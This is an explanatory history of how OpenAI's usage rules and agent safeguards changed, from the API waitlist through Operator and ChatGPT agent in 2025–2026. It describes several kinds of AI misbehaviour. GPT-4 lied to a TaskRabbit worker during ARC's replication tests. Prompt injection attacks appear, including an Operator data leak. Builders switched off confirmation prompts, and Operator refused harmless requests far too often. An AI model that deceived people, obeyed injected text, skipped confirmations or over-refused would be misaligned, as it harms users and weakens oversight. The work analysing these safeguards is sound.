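OpenAI did not mention the cost of reviewing applications in these explanations, but the number of possible applicants had grown quickly. By November 2021, when the waitlist ended, tens of thousands of developers were using its API. The two-month wait suggests that the company probably could not keep up with applications.

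The cost of reviewing applications is a weaker explanation on its own. If 20,000 developers had each submitted one application a year, and each review had taken half an hour, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours a year, or the work of five or six full-time employees. More thorough reviews would have taken several times as long, and every new feature could have required another review. Still, a company with OpenAI's backing could have afforded quick checks. Delay was probably the bigger problem, since a start-up that waits two months for permission may turn to a competitor. OpenAI has also since resumed reviewing some products, including apps that developers submit for use inside ChatGPT, as described in its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*.

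### ChatGPT and the open-ended chatbot

On 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped registering applications, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free. Users could talk to it about almost anything. OpenAI had rarely, if ever, approved such open-ended chatbots from its customers, and its staff had explained in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that the rules limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose".

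The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The guidelines applied to OpenAI's customers, and the company had more control over its own chatbot than over theirs, because it ran the interface and could retrain the model when something went wrong. But the risks it had cited for the old rules, such as false medical information and encouragement of self-harm, do not depend on who operates the chatbot.

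OpenAI relied mainly on training to reduce these risks. As OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch announcement, human trainers first wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, then adjusted ChatGPT to give answers that score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human judgement to shape the model before release, but no one reads an individual answer before the user does.

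The announcement illustrates the effect with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier model trained in a similar way, wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit.

OpenAI also used its moderation classifiers to warn about or block certain unsafe content, and it asked users to report harmful answers and mistakes by the filter. A feedback contest offered up to $500 in API credits. Users thus helped find problems that OpenAI's reviewers would once have looked for before launch.

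When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content. The model could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question. In 2021 OpenAI had treated this kind of unreliability as a reason to limit chatbots to a few topics, but it released ChatGPT despite these faults.

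Customers soon had the same freedom. When OpenAI gave developers access to ChatGPT's model in March 2023, it advertised Snapchat's My AI as a "friendly, customizable chatbot" and praised the language-learning product Speak for "true open-ended conversational practice". Under the old guidelines, either description would have counted against an application.

The exact date when the rule on chatbots lapsed is unclear. OpenAI may have relaxed it with the new categories in June 2022 or with the outcomes-based approach in October. ChatGPT's launch showed that OpenAI now considered a general-purpose chatbot an acceptable product, though the launch did not change the conditions for customers.

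### The combined policy of February 2023

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and its rules on content into a single usage policy. The policy's main list named activities and harms instead of types of software, and had no entry for open-ended chatbots, tweet generators or long texts. The outcomes-based approach the company had mentioned probably meant that a developer could build almost any kind of application as long as it did not serve a prohibited purpose.

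Many of the prohibitions were familiar, such as those on malware, "fraudulent or deceptive activity" and "political campaigning or lobbying". Two broad entries covered activities with a "high risk of physical harm" or a "high risk of economic harm". Others covered professional advice and official decisions, and they differed in how far human review could make a use acceptable.

The policy banned the unauthorised practice of law and "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information". It worded the rule for tailored financial advice in the same way, so a firm could let the model draft advice on a client's pension if a qualified adviser reviewed it. The older suggestion of a "human in the loop" had not required the reviewer to be competent in the subject.

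The policy made no such exception for health. Customers could not use the models for "telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition", or for giving instructions on how to cure or treat one. The policy also banned "high risk government decision-making". Read literally, it prohibited automated diagnoses and automated high-risk government decisions even if a doctor or official approved them.

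For less sensitive uses, OpenAI relied on disclosure. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law, and those that wrote or summarised news, needed a disclaimer saying they used AI and explaining its possible limitations. Chatbots and other automated systems had to tell users they were dealing with an AI. A product that simulated another person needed that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", unless it was a chatbot depicting a historical public figure.

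Under these rules, Jason Rohrer would not have needed approval to launch Project December, and a clearly labelled simulation of a dead person could have been permissible. Sexual conversations would still have broken the ban on adult content. OpenAI could have monitored the prompts and replies itself, so the privacy dispute might have remained.

If OpenAI discovered a violation, it could ask the developer to make changes, and it could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations. Because the company no longer examined customers' arrangements in advance, the requirement for a qualified reviewer in law and finance depended largely on customers' willingness to follow it.

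### Human review as advice

For most other uses, OpenAI now only recommended human review of outputs. In 2021, Tingiris had told readers that following the company's guide to safe development would improve an application's chances of approval. Developers lost that incentive when OpenAI stopped approving applications. The October 2022 form "strongly" recommended the guide but required developers only to comply with the use case policy and send end-user IDs.

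The current version, OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, still advises developers in 2026 to have a person review outputs before anyone uses them, "wherever possible". OpenAI considers this especially important in high-stakes fields and for code. It says reviewers should understand the system's limitations and have whatever they need to verify the output. If an application summarises notes, for example, the reviewer should be able to consult the original notes easily. A reviewer who sees only the summary may not notice that the model has left out an important detail, such as an allergy.

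Several of the old conditions for approval remain in the same guide as recommendations. OpenAI advises developers to test their applications with hostile inputs, restrict what users can enter, and provide a way to report problems, with a person monitoring the reports. It still suggests limiting the length of outputs to reduce misuse, although such limits made little difference in the pilot. It also recommends end-user IDs, now called safety identifiers, which it used to require before launch.

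Some customers who use OpenAI's models through another company face stricter terms. Databricks, which offers the models on its data platform, has *Mitigation requirements* that require customers to keep chat applications "grounded or topical", so that users cannot enter any request they like and get unrestricted output. They also require human review of code. OpenAI itself now requires prior approval only for certain uses, such as national security and law enforcement.

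## 2023 to mid-2024: models are connected to tools

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to other companies' services five weeks after merging its rules into a single usage policy. The chatbot could now look up flights and fill a shopping basket.

### How a model books a hotel room

A language model can act only through software that treats some of its text as an instruction. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates*, published on 13 June 2023, explains how developers could build such software. The developer describes to the model each function, or operation, that the software can perform. OpenAI had trained its models to recognise when a request called for one of these functions and to reply in a fixed format with the function's name and the details it needs. For example, if a user asks the software to email Anya about coffee next Friday, the model returns a request to run "send_email" with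 a recipient and a message.

Suppose a travel app has one function that searches for hotels and another that books a room. A user asks the app to book a room in Lisbon on Friday for less than €150. The app sends the user's message to the model, along with descriptions of both functions. The model returns a request to search, with the city, date and price limit filled in. This request has no effect outside the app until the app's code runs the search. The code then sends the model a list of the three hotels it found. The model returns a request to book the cheapest room with the user's saved card. The app's code makes the booking and sends the confirmation number to the model, which writes a message telling the user that the room is reserved.

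The programmer Willison (2023) recognised this as a version of ReAct, an existing technique in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model chooses each step based on the last result, and the cycle can run twice, as in the booking, or hundreds of times.

If the developer wants a person to approve the booking, the natural time to ask is just before the app's code makes it. The app can show the user the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms, and wait for a click. As with the lender's loan decisions, a provider that monitors only the model's output cannot easily tell whether the app includes this step.

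The search results can also misdirect the model, because it reads them as text, just as it reads the user's request. If a hotel's description contains the words "book this room for fourteen nights", the model may try to do so. This is a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that makes an agent follow instructions its user did not give.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI introduced tools in ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Slack, created the first plugins, which let the model send requests to their services. Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation, and the model then used them as needed. OpenAI gave booking flights and ordering food as examples, and described what plugins could do for users as "safe, constrained actions".

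OpenAI strictly limited two plugins that it ran itself. Its web browser could send only GET requests, the kind that retrieve a page, so it could read a hotel's website but not submit the booking form. Its code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) without internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the interpreter less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

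Other companies' plugins could do more. OpenAI and outside testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI responded by restricting risky behaviour, showing users more clearly when a plugin was operating, and releasing plugins first to a small group of developers and paying subscribers. It did not promise that ChatGPT would ask for confirmation before every action.

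In a company demonstration described in ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT found a recipe and put together an order for the ingredients on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. It then sent the user to Instacart's site, where they could remove any wrong ingredients before paying. OpenAI's announcement did not require other plugins to leave the last step to the user.

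The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* objected that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. It reported that about a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that let it take actions in more than 5,000 apps. The newsletter said OpenAI had likely put pressure on Anthropic to follow. That is plausible, but the newsletter's main evidence was the timing, and Anthropic may already have been working on the connection.

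### Auto-GPT

Developers could build agents without waiting for plugins. At the end of March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The user gave it a few goals, such as researching a market and writing a report. The program sent these to the model with a list of available commands, which included searching the web, writing files and running code. The model returned a plan and a command. The program carried out the command and added the result to its next request to the model.

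By default, Auto-GPT ran each command only after its user approved it. Users could approve several commands in advance, or choose a "continuous mode" in which the program ran commands without approval. The program's author and users, not OpenAI, decided how much human review there would be. Auto-GPT needed only ordinary API access. GPT-4 still had a waitlist, but the program could also run on GPT-3.5, which had no waitlist.

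OpenAI's usage policy did not address this kind of program. OpenAI's February 2023 list of disallowed uses has no entry for agents or for running a model in a loop. *Shadow Alignment* (2023), a study of how easily people can remove models' safeguards, quotes a more detailed version that prohibited "automated determinations of eligibility" for credit, employment, education and public assistance. Using Auto-GPT to reject job applicants would have broken that rule, as would using a much simpler program. The bans on fraud and malware also applied.

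The review that OpenAI abolished in 2022 might not have covered Auto-GPT. It applied to developers who served the model's output to more than five people, but each Auto-GPT user ran a separate copy with their own API key. Cohere's undated rule requiring a human in the loop, read literally, prohibits Auto-GPT's continuous mode, but it did not apply because Auto-GPT ran on OpenAI's models.

### The test of autonomous replication

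Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, test it for some of the dangers of such agents. ARC examined whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, lists tasks that included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, conducting a phishing attack against a particular person and hiding the model's traces on the server it was using.

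ARC found early versions of GPT-4 "ineffective" at autonomous replication. However, it had not trained them further for these tasks, and the released version had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in the system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own additional training.

One episode attracted more attention than the overall result. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

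GPT-4 had more help than many readers realised. In ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers explain that they let people help the agent when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of current models. A researcher also copied the model's messages into the TaskRabbit chat and could have intervened. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly during a task, but weak evidence that it could have hired the worker unaided.

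The TaskRabbit incident also exposed a gap in the disclosure rules. OpenAI required automated systems to tell "users" they were dealing with an AI, but the TaskRabbit worker was not a user of the system in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), forbade customers to use results to convince "a natural person" that they were communicating with another person. That wording would protect anyone an agent contacts.

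Later tests were more systematic. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), from the same testing team, built four simple agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* and gave them much less human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had failed the replication tasks in all 100 trials, though it completed some intermediate steps. These results from early models do not apply to 2026 models.

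### Confirmation becomes a setting

When OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, it acknowledged that text from a tool could cause the model to take unintended actions. It said developers "can protect their applications" by using information only from trusted tools and by asking users to confirm actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. In the travel app, a confirmation prompt before payment could stop both a mistaken booking and one caused by a prompt injection. But developers could ignore this advice without breaching the usage policy.

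OpenAI had more control over custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that it announced on 6 November 2023. Builders could connect a GPT to outside services through "actions". The launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs*, said users would choose whether a GPT could send data to such a service.

Builders could also mark individual actions as consequential or not consequential. A script by the developer adamaltman shows that this option existed by 29 November. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as its example of a consequential action. ChatGPT must ask the user to confirm a consequential action every time, but it offers an "always allow" button for actions marked as not consequential. If the builder doesn't mark an action, ChatGPT treats it as consequential unless it is a GET request.

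This default is sensible because searching for hotels usually involves a GET request and booking one usually does not. But it is crude because the type of request does not show how much is at stake. Unless the builder changes the setting, ChatGPT must ask the user every time it adds an item to a to-do list, but it can send private information in a GET request without asking once the user has clicked "always allow".

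Some builders found the confirmation prompts a nuisance. In the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one reported that marking a request as not consequential worked even though it was not a GET request, and another called this "a game changer". A builder could therefore override OpenAI's default and have a hotel's GPT offer "always allow" for paid bookings. A user who accepted would not see a confirmation prompt for the next booking.

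Microsoft used the same setting in its 365 Copilot assistant and gave developers firmer guidance. Its *API plugin confirmation prompts* recommends that developers generally mark an action as consequential if it has side effects in an outside system. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users more choices. According to *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may be able to have ChatGPT always ask for approval, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically.

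### OpenAI's proposals for governing agents

In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper proposing seven practices for making agents safer. In an example from the introduction, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The provider could have trained a more reliable model, the developer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues argue for agreeing in advance on what each should do.

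The first practice is to test whether an agent suits its task. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing parts of the task separately, especially risky ones such as payments, and then testing the whole agent in realistic conditions.

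Where tests cannot establish that an agent is reliable enough, the paper recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. Developers might also forbid some actions, or make an agent stop periodically until a person lets it continue. Blocking an action may not be enough, since the agent might email someone and persuade them to do it.

The third practice is to give agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. An agent that is unsure what its user wants should ask, though frequent questions would make it tiresome to use. The fourth is to let users see what the agent has done and why. The paper recommends a record of the agent's actions as a lighter alternative to approval, and says that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. By that standard, an agent could reserve a table without asking but should get approval before booking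 a non-refundable flight. The paper also suggests showing users the model's written reasoning, but warns that models do not always rely on it.

Users will not have time to read every record, so the fifth practice is to have a second AI system monitor the agent. The monitor can check far more actions than a person can, but it adds costs and may threaten users' privacy. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text.

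The last two practices concern what happens when something goes wrong. An agent could carry an identifier that lets others trace it to a responsible person, particularly for financial transactions. Users should also be able to shut it down at any time, along with any other agents it has started. Stopping halfway can cause problems. If an agent has sent two of five meeting invitations, for example, it should have a message ready to tell the two people invited that the meeting may not take place.

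The paper recommends human approval but cautions that it may not always work. Users may lack the context to understand what they are approving, and if they have to approve many actions, they will spend less time on each. The paper suggests minimum review times to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", but leaves open which methods are best and how to measure whether human oversight is meaningful. The Lisbon booking illustrates both problems. A user who is asked only whether to run "book_hotel" has too little information to decide, and one who has just approved twenty harmless searches may approve the payment without checking it.

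The authors also expected competition to weaken oversight. A software company that believes its rivals use coding agents without supervision may feel compelled to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to be more careful.

OpenAI announced *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* alongside grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the subject. The paper proposed practices for discussion and did not bind anyone. It did not yet offer strong recommendations on how to assign accountability.

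### The policy of January 2024

OpenAI revised its usage policy on 10 January 2024, the day it opened the GPT Store, where users could share their custom GPTs (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription*, 2024). The revision separated the rules for API developers from those for people building GPTs.

OpenAI's rules for API developers prohibited "high-stakes automated decisions" in areas such as credit, employment, housing and law enforcement. They also required developers to ensure that chatbots and other automated systems told people they were dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious from context. The new disclosure rule referred to people and not just users, so it would arguably have covered the TaskRabbit worker.

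The closest thing to a rule on agents' actions was OpenAI's ban on custom GPTs taking unauthorised action on users' behalf (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). It would forbid a travel GPT from booking a room for someone who had only asked about prices. It did not require a confirmation prompt, and a user who had clicked "always allow" had presumably authorised later bookings. OpenAI's rules for API developers did not include this ban.

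OpenAI also used automated and manual review to check GPTs before they appeared in the store. This partly restored the pre-launch approval it had abolished in 2022, but the review missed some violations. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), a study of custom GPTs, reports that GPTs that break OpenAI's rules appear to be widespread.

A lender that let a model reject applicants automatically would therefore have broken a specific rule, but no specific rule required the travel app's developer to make the agent ask customers before spending their money. If the agent booked the wrong week, a customer could lose several hundred euros. The rules on credit and employment decisions would not apply, and the ban on fraud would not cover an honest mistake.

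There was a reasonable case for leaving such actions to developers. A general rule requiring approval would have had to distinguish a weather lookup from a bank transfer, and OpenAI's researchers had just listed which actions need approval as a question they could not yet answer. Also, most mistakes by an AI travel agent harm the customer who chose to use it, whereas a rejected loan applicant may never have agreed to deal with an AI.

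But OpenAI could have set a minimum without a complete answer, by making confirmation of purchases a condition of using the API. Its developer announcement in June 2023, almost seven months before it revised the policy, had already advised developers to ask for confirmation before sending emails, posting publicly or making purchases. ChatGPT also asked for confirmation by default before many GPT actions, but OpenAI left confirmation as advice for developers using the API.

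## October 2024 to 2025: agents that operate browsers and computers

With function calling, a model could use only the operations that a developer had described to it. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. These agents can try to use almost any website or program, including those with no interface built for AI.

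### Screenshots and clicks

The agent works in a loop. Software sends the model a screenshot and the user's request. The model works out what is on the screen and returns a command, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. The software carries out the command and sends the model a new screenshot. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the company's model also reasons in writing before each step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account. It continues until it considers the task complete or needs the user.

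Anthropic trained its model, Claude, to count how many pixels the cursor must move to click in the right place. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and generalised from them surprisingly fast. Because Claude sees the screen as a series of still images, it can miss a notification that appears only briefly.

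Working through clicks made confirmation harder to enforce. With custom GPTs, software could tell from the type of request whether to ask the user to confirm. But a click command is the same whether the cursor is over a photograph of a hotel room or the button that pays for the room. Knowing when to ask requires interpreting the screen, and OpenAI relied on the model to do this. Confirmation became a trained behaviour, which a provider can measure but which sometimes fails.

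### What the companies advertised and what they warned about

Anthropic released its "computer use" feature to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) recommended it for repetitive processes, building and testing software, and open-ended research. For example, Claude could fill in a form with data from a spreadsheet and the web. DoorDash, Canva and other companies were already trying it on tasks that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

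Anthropic also called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people generally score 70 to 75 percent. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude once accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage. Another time it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

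Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to supply the computer and send Claude the screenshots. They therefore decided which accounts Claude could reach and whether anyone watched. Anthropic ran classifiers to detect harmful use. With the US elections two weeks away, it also had systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. OpenAI had dealt with a similar worry in 2021 by refusing to approve tweet generators, whereas Anthropic let developers launch what they liked and tried to influence what the model did.

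OpenAI introduced Operator on 23 January 2025 for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator required no programming, because it used a browser that OpenAI ran for the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) suggested using it to fill out forms, order groceries, book a campsite or buy a personalised mug, and told businesses that agents could bring them more sales. In a demonstration described in Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025), Operator was given a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked to buy the items from Instacart. In the 2023 plugin demonstration, ChatGPT had only filled the basket and sent the user to Instacart to pay.

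OpenAI described Operator as a research preview that might make mistakes, and said it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. In a small set of trials, Operator correctly put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in three of ten.

ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025 and replaced Operator within weeks. It combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, and could also run code and read the user's email and files through connectors. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. Nineteen months earlier, Shavit and colleagues had used a similar errand, shopping for a Japanese cheesecake, to show how an agent could go wrong.

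OpenAI warned that the new agent's "overall risk profile" was higher than before because the agent had more tools and more users. The company advised people to disconnect any data source that a task did not require.

Google included agents in a limited release with its Gemini 2.0 models at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025).

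### Safeguards in the browser

Shavit and colleagues had left open which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company decided where people should intervene in its own product. OpenAI sorted tasks, and the individual actions they involve, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before it finalised an action with effects outside the browser, such as placing an order, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. The security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted the instructions that OpenAI gave the model. As quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025), they require confirmation before the last step of such a task and include the line "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart".

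Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs. OpenAI did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed during a takeover. Leaving CAPTCHAs to the user also avoided repeating the episode in which GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve one.

OpenAI required users to supervise Operator on email and financial sites. In this "watch mode", the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This put the user on the loop. The software could detect whether the page was open and the user active, but not whether the user was paying attention.

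OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks even if the user would have approved every step. These included bank transfers, buying or selling shares, and decisions about job applications. OpenAI also blocked many gambling sites and sellers of drugs and guns. A separate AI model, which OpenAI called a monitor, checked the screen for prompt injections and paused the task if it found something suspicious. OpenAI kept the same combination of confirmations, watch mode, refusals and the monitor when it moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025.

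OpenAI kept these safeguards in ChatGPT agent and added a few others because the agent could do more. Programs it ran could send only GET requests, and only to download images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory in agent mode so that an attacker could not trick the agent into revealing what it remembered about the user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said OpenAI might revisit these two limits and watch mode. All three were product settings that OpenAI could relax without rewriting its usage policy.

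### Buying a pair of shoes

OpenAI's example of a risky task was buying shoes. The table shows the steps when a customer uses Operator to buy a pair from a shop where they have an account but are not signed in.

| Stage | What Operator does | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Waits for instructions | Describe the shoes, size and budget |
| Search | Opens shops' websites and compares shoes | Nothing |
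| Basket | Adds a pair without asking | Nothing |
| Sign-in | Stops at the login page | Take over and enter the password |
| CAPTCHA, if the shop uses one | Stops | Solve it |
| Payment details | Stops at the card form | Take over and enter the card number |
| Order | Asks whether to place the order | Approve, correct or cancel it |
| Receipt, if the user wants it checked | Opens the user's email in watch mode | Stay active and keep the page open |
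| Any page the monitor finds suspicious | Pauses | Decide whether to continue |

The first purchase therefore required the user's attention at least three times after the request, but the second might require it only once. Operator kept users signed in between sessions by default, and many shops store a customer's card, so the user may not have had to take over again to sign in or enter card details. The confirmation before the order was then the only required check before payment. The user would notice a wrong colour or size there only if the prompt, or the page behind it, showed these details and the user read them.

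### How often the agents asked

OpenAI first measured how many mistakes the model made without safeguards. It ran 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious. The model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item from a restaurant.

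OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. It also tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. The two figures are so close that the risk estimate probably assumes users catch every mistake they are asked about. OpenAI's tests did not examine whether users do, although Shavit and colleagues had warned that they might not.

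Operator also refused too many harmless requests. On a standard test, it avoided needless refusals in only 55 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version cautious, and it declined 94 percent of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to decline, such as bank transfers.

ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91 percent of the relevant cases, about as often as Operator, though OpenAI thought flaws in the test made the figure too low. But it always asked before completing a financial transaction or changing who could access a document, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. OpenAI had evidently concentrated on the actions that could hurt users most. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less often than Operator on o3 did, at 89 percent compared with 98 percent.

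The general confirmation rate has hardly changed since. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported 93 or 94 percent for the three versions of the model, and 98 to 100 percent for financial transactions. By then, developers who used the API could supply their own policy on which actions needed confirmation, while OpenAI kept a separate policy for high-risk actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more useful test, since it counts bad outcomes and not just failures to ask questions. OpenAI had its models work in realistic office applications, including email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but there was always a safe way to complete the task. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests. With the policy, which users get by default,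 the rate fell to 7.4 percent. For Astra, released in September 2026, the rate was 6.8 percent without the policy and 4.3 percent with it.

The older model depended heavily on being told when to ask the user. Astra avoided most of the same mistakes without those instructions, and adding them lowered its overall rate of bad outcomes only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. The tests were deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower, but the results suggest that telling a model to ask cannot prevent every unauthorised purchase.

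### How often prompt injection succeeded

Prompt injection is particularly dangerous for a browser agent, which reads pages written by strangers while signed in to its user's accounts. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios. Without protection, the model followed the injected instructions in 62 percent of them. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47 percent, and the finished model, after further training, followed them in 23 percent. OpenAI had chosen scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, so these figures do not describe the average web page. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

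The monitor did well on attacks that OpenAI knew about. It detected 76 of 77 injection attempts from sessions in which testers attacked the product, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If a task takes 50 screens and the false alarms are spread evenly, about one task in six would pause unnecessarily. Most web pages contain no attack, so users would probably see far more false alarms than correct ones and might learn to click past all of them.

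New attacks were harder for the monitor to detect. After one testing session turned up attacks it had missed, its detection rate was 79 percent, and OpenAI raised it to 99 percent in a day. Updating the monitor so quickly was valuable, but someone had to discover each new attack method first.

In February 2025 Rehberger demonstrated an attack on the released version of Operator. According to Willison (2025), the agent opened a Hacker News account the user was already signed in to, copied the private email address and leaked it by typing it into a text box. A web page can transmit text as it is typed, before anyone presses "submit". A confirmation prompt before the final step may therefore come too late to protect private data, even though it works well for purchases.

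ChatGPT agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages. It ignored them in 95 percent of the visual-browser tests, compared with 82 percent for the original Operator and 89 percent for the o3 version. But it was somewhat worse at resisting data theft, even though OpenAI had connected it to more of its users' data. In tests of attacks designed to make the agent fetch private information and send it away, ChatGPT agent resisted 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Operator on o3. These tests covered the model alone, without the monitor or confirmations.

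Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker that combined known methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The extension's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6 percent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

How often attacks succeed depends greatly on where the agent works and how many times the attacker can try. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent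 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in more than 85 percent of cases within ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

The newest models resist these attacks far better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood them in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. On a Gray Swan benchmark with the same number of attempts, OpenAI reported attack success rates of 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan figures cover coding and other tools as well as computer use, so they aren't rates for browsers alone.

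### The duties of the user

OpenAI published separate guidelines for using Operator when it launched the product, and updated them for ChatGPT agent. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets rules for the person who gives the agent its task. Users must be at least 18. They may not use the agent for fraud, spam, fake reviews, impersonation, harassment or anything illegal, and they may not hide AI's role in their dealings with others.

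Two other rules concern autonomy more directly. Users should not have the agent make automated decisions "without human involvement" in sensitive areas, including credit, employment, housing, education, insurance, migration and law enforcement, and they should not automate share trading or other investment transactions. A final rule forbids bypassing safety measures, which presumably includes writing a script to keep watch mode from noticing that the user is absent.

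Earlier rules on autonomy had mostly applied to developers. In 2021, a developer needed OpenAI's approval for a tenant-screening tool, and under the January 2024 policy could not let the tool decide automatically. With ChatGPT agent, a landlord can ask the agent to screen tenants with a one-sentence prompt. Because there is no outside developer, the landlord is responsible for involving a person.

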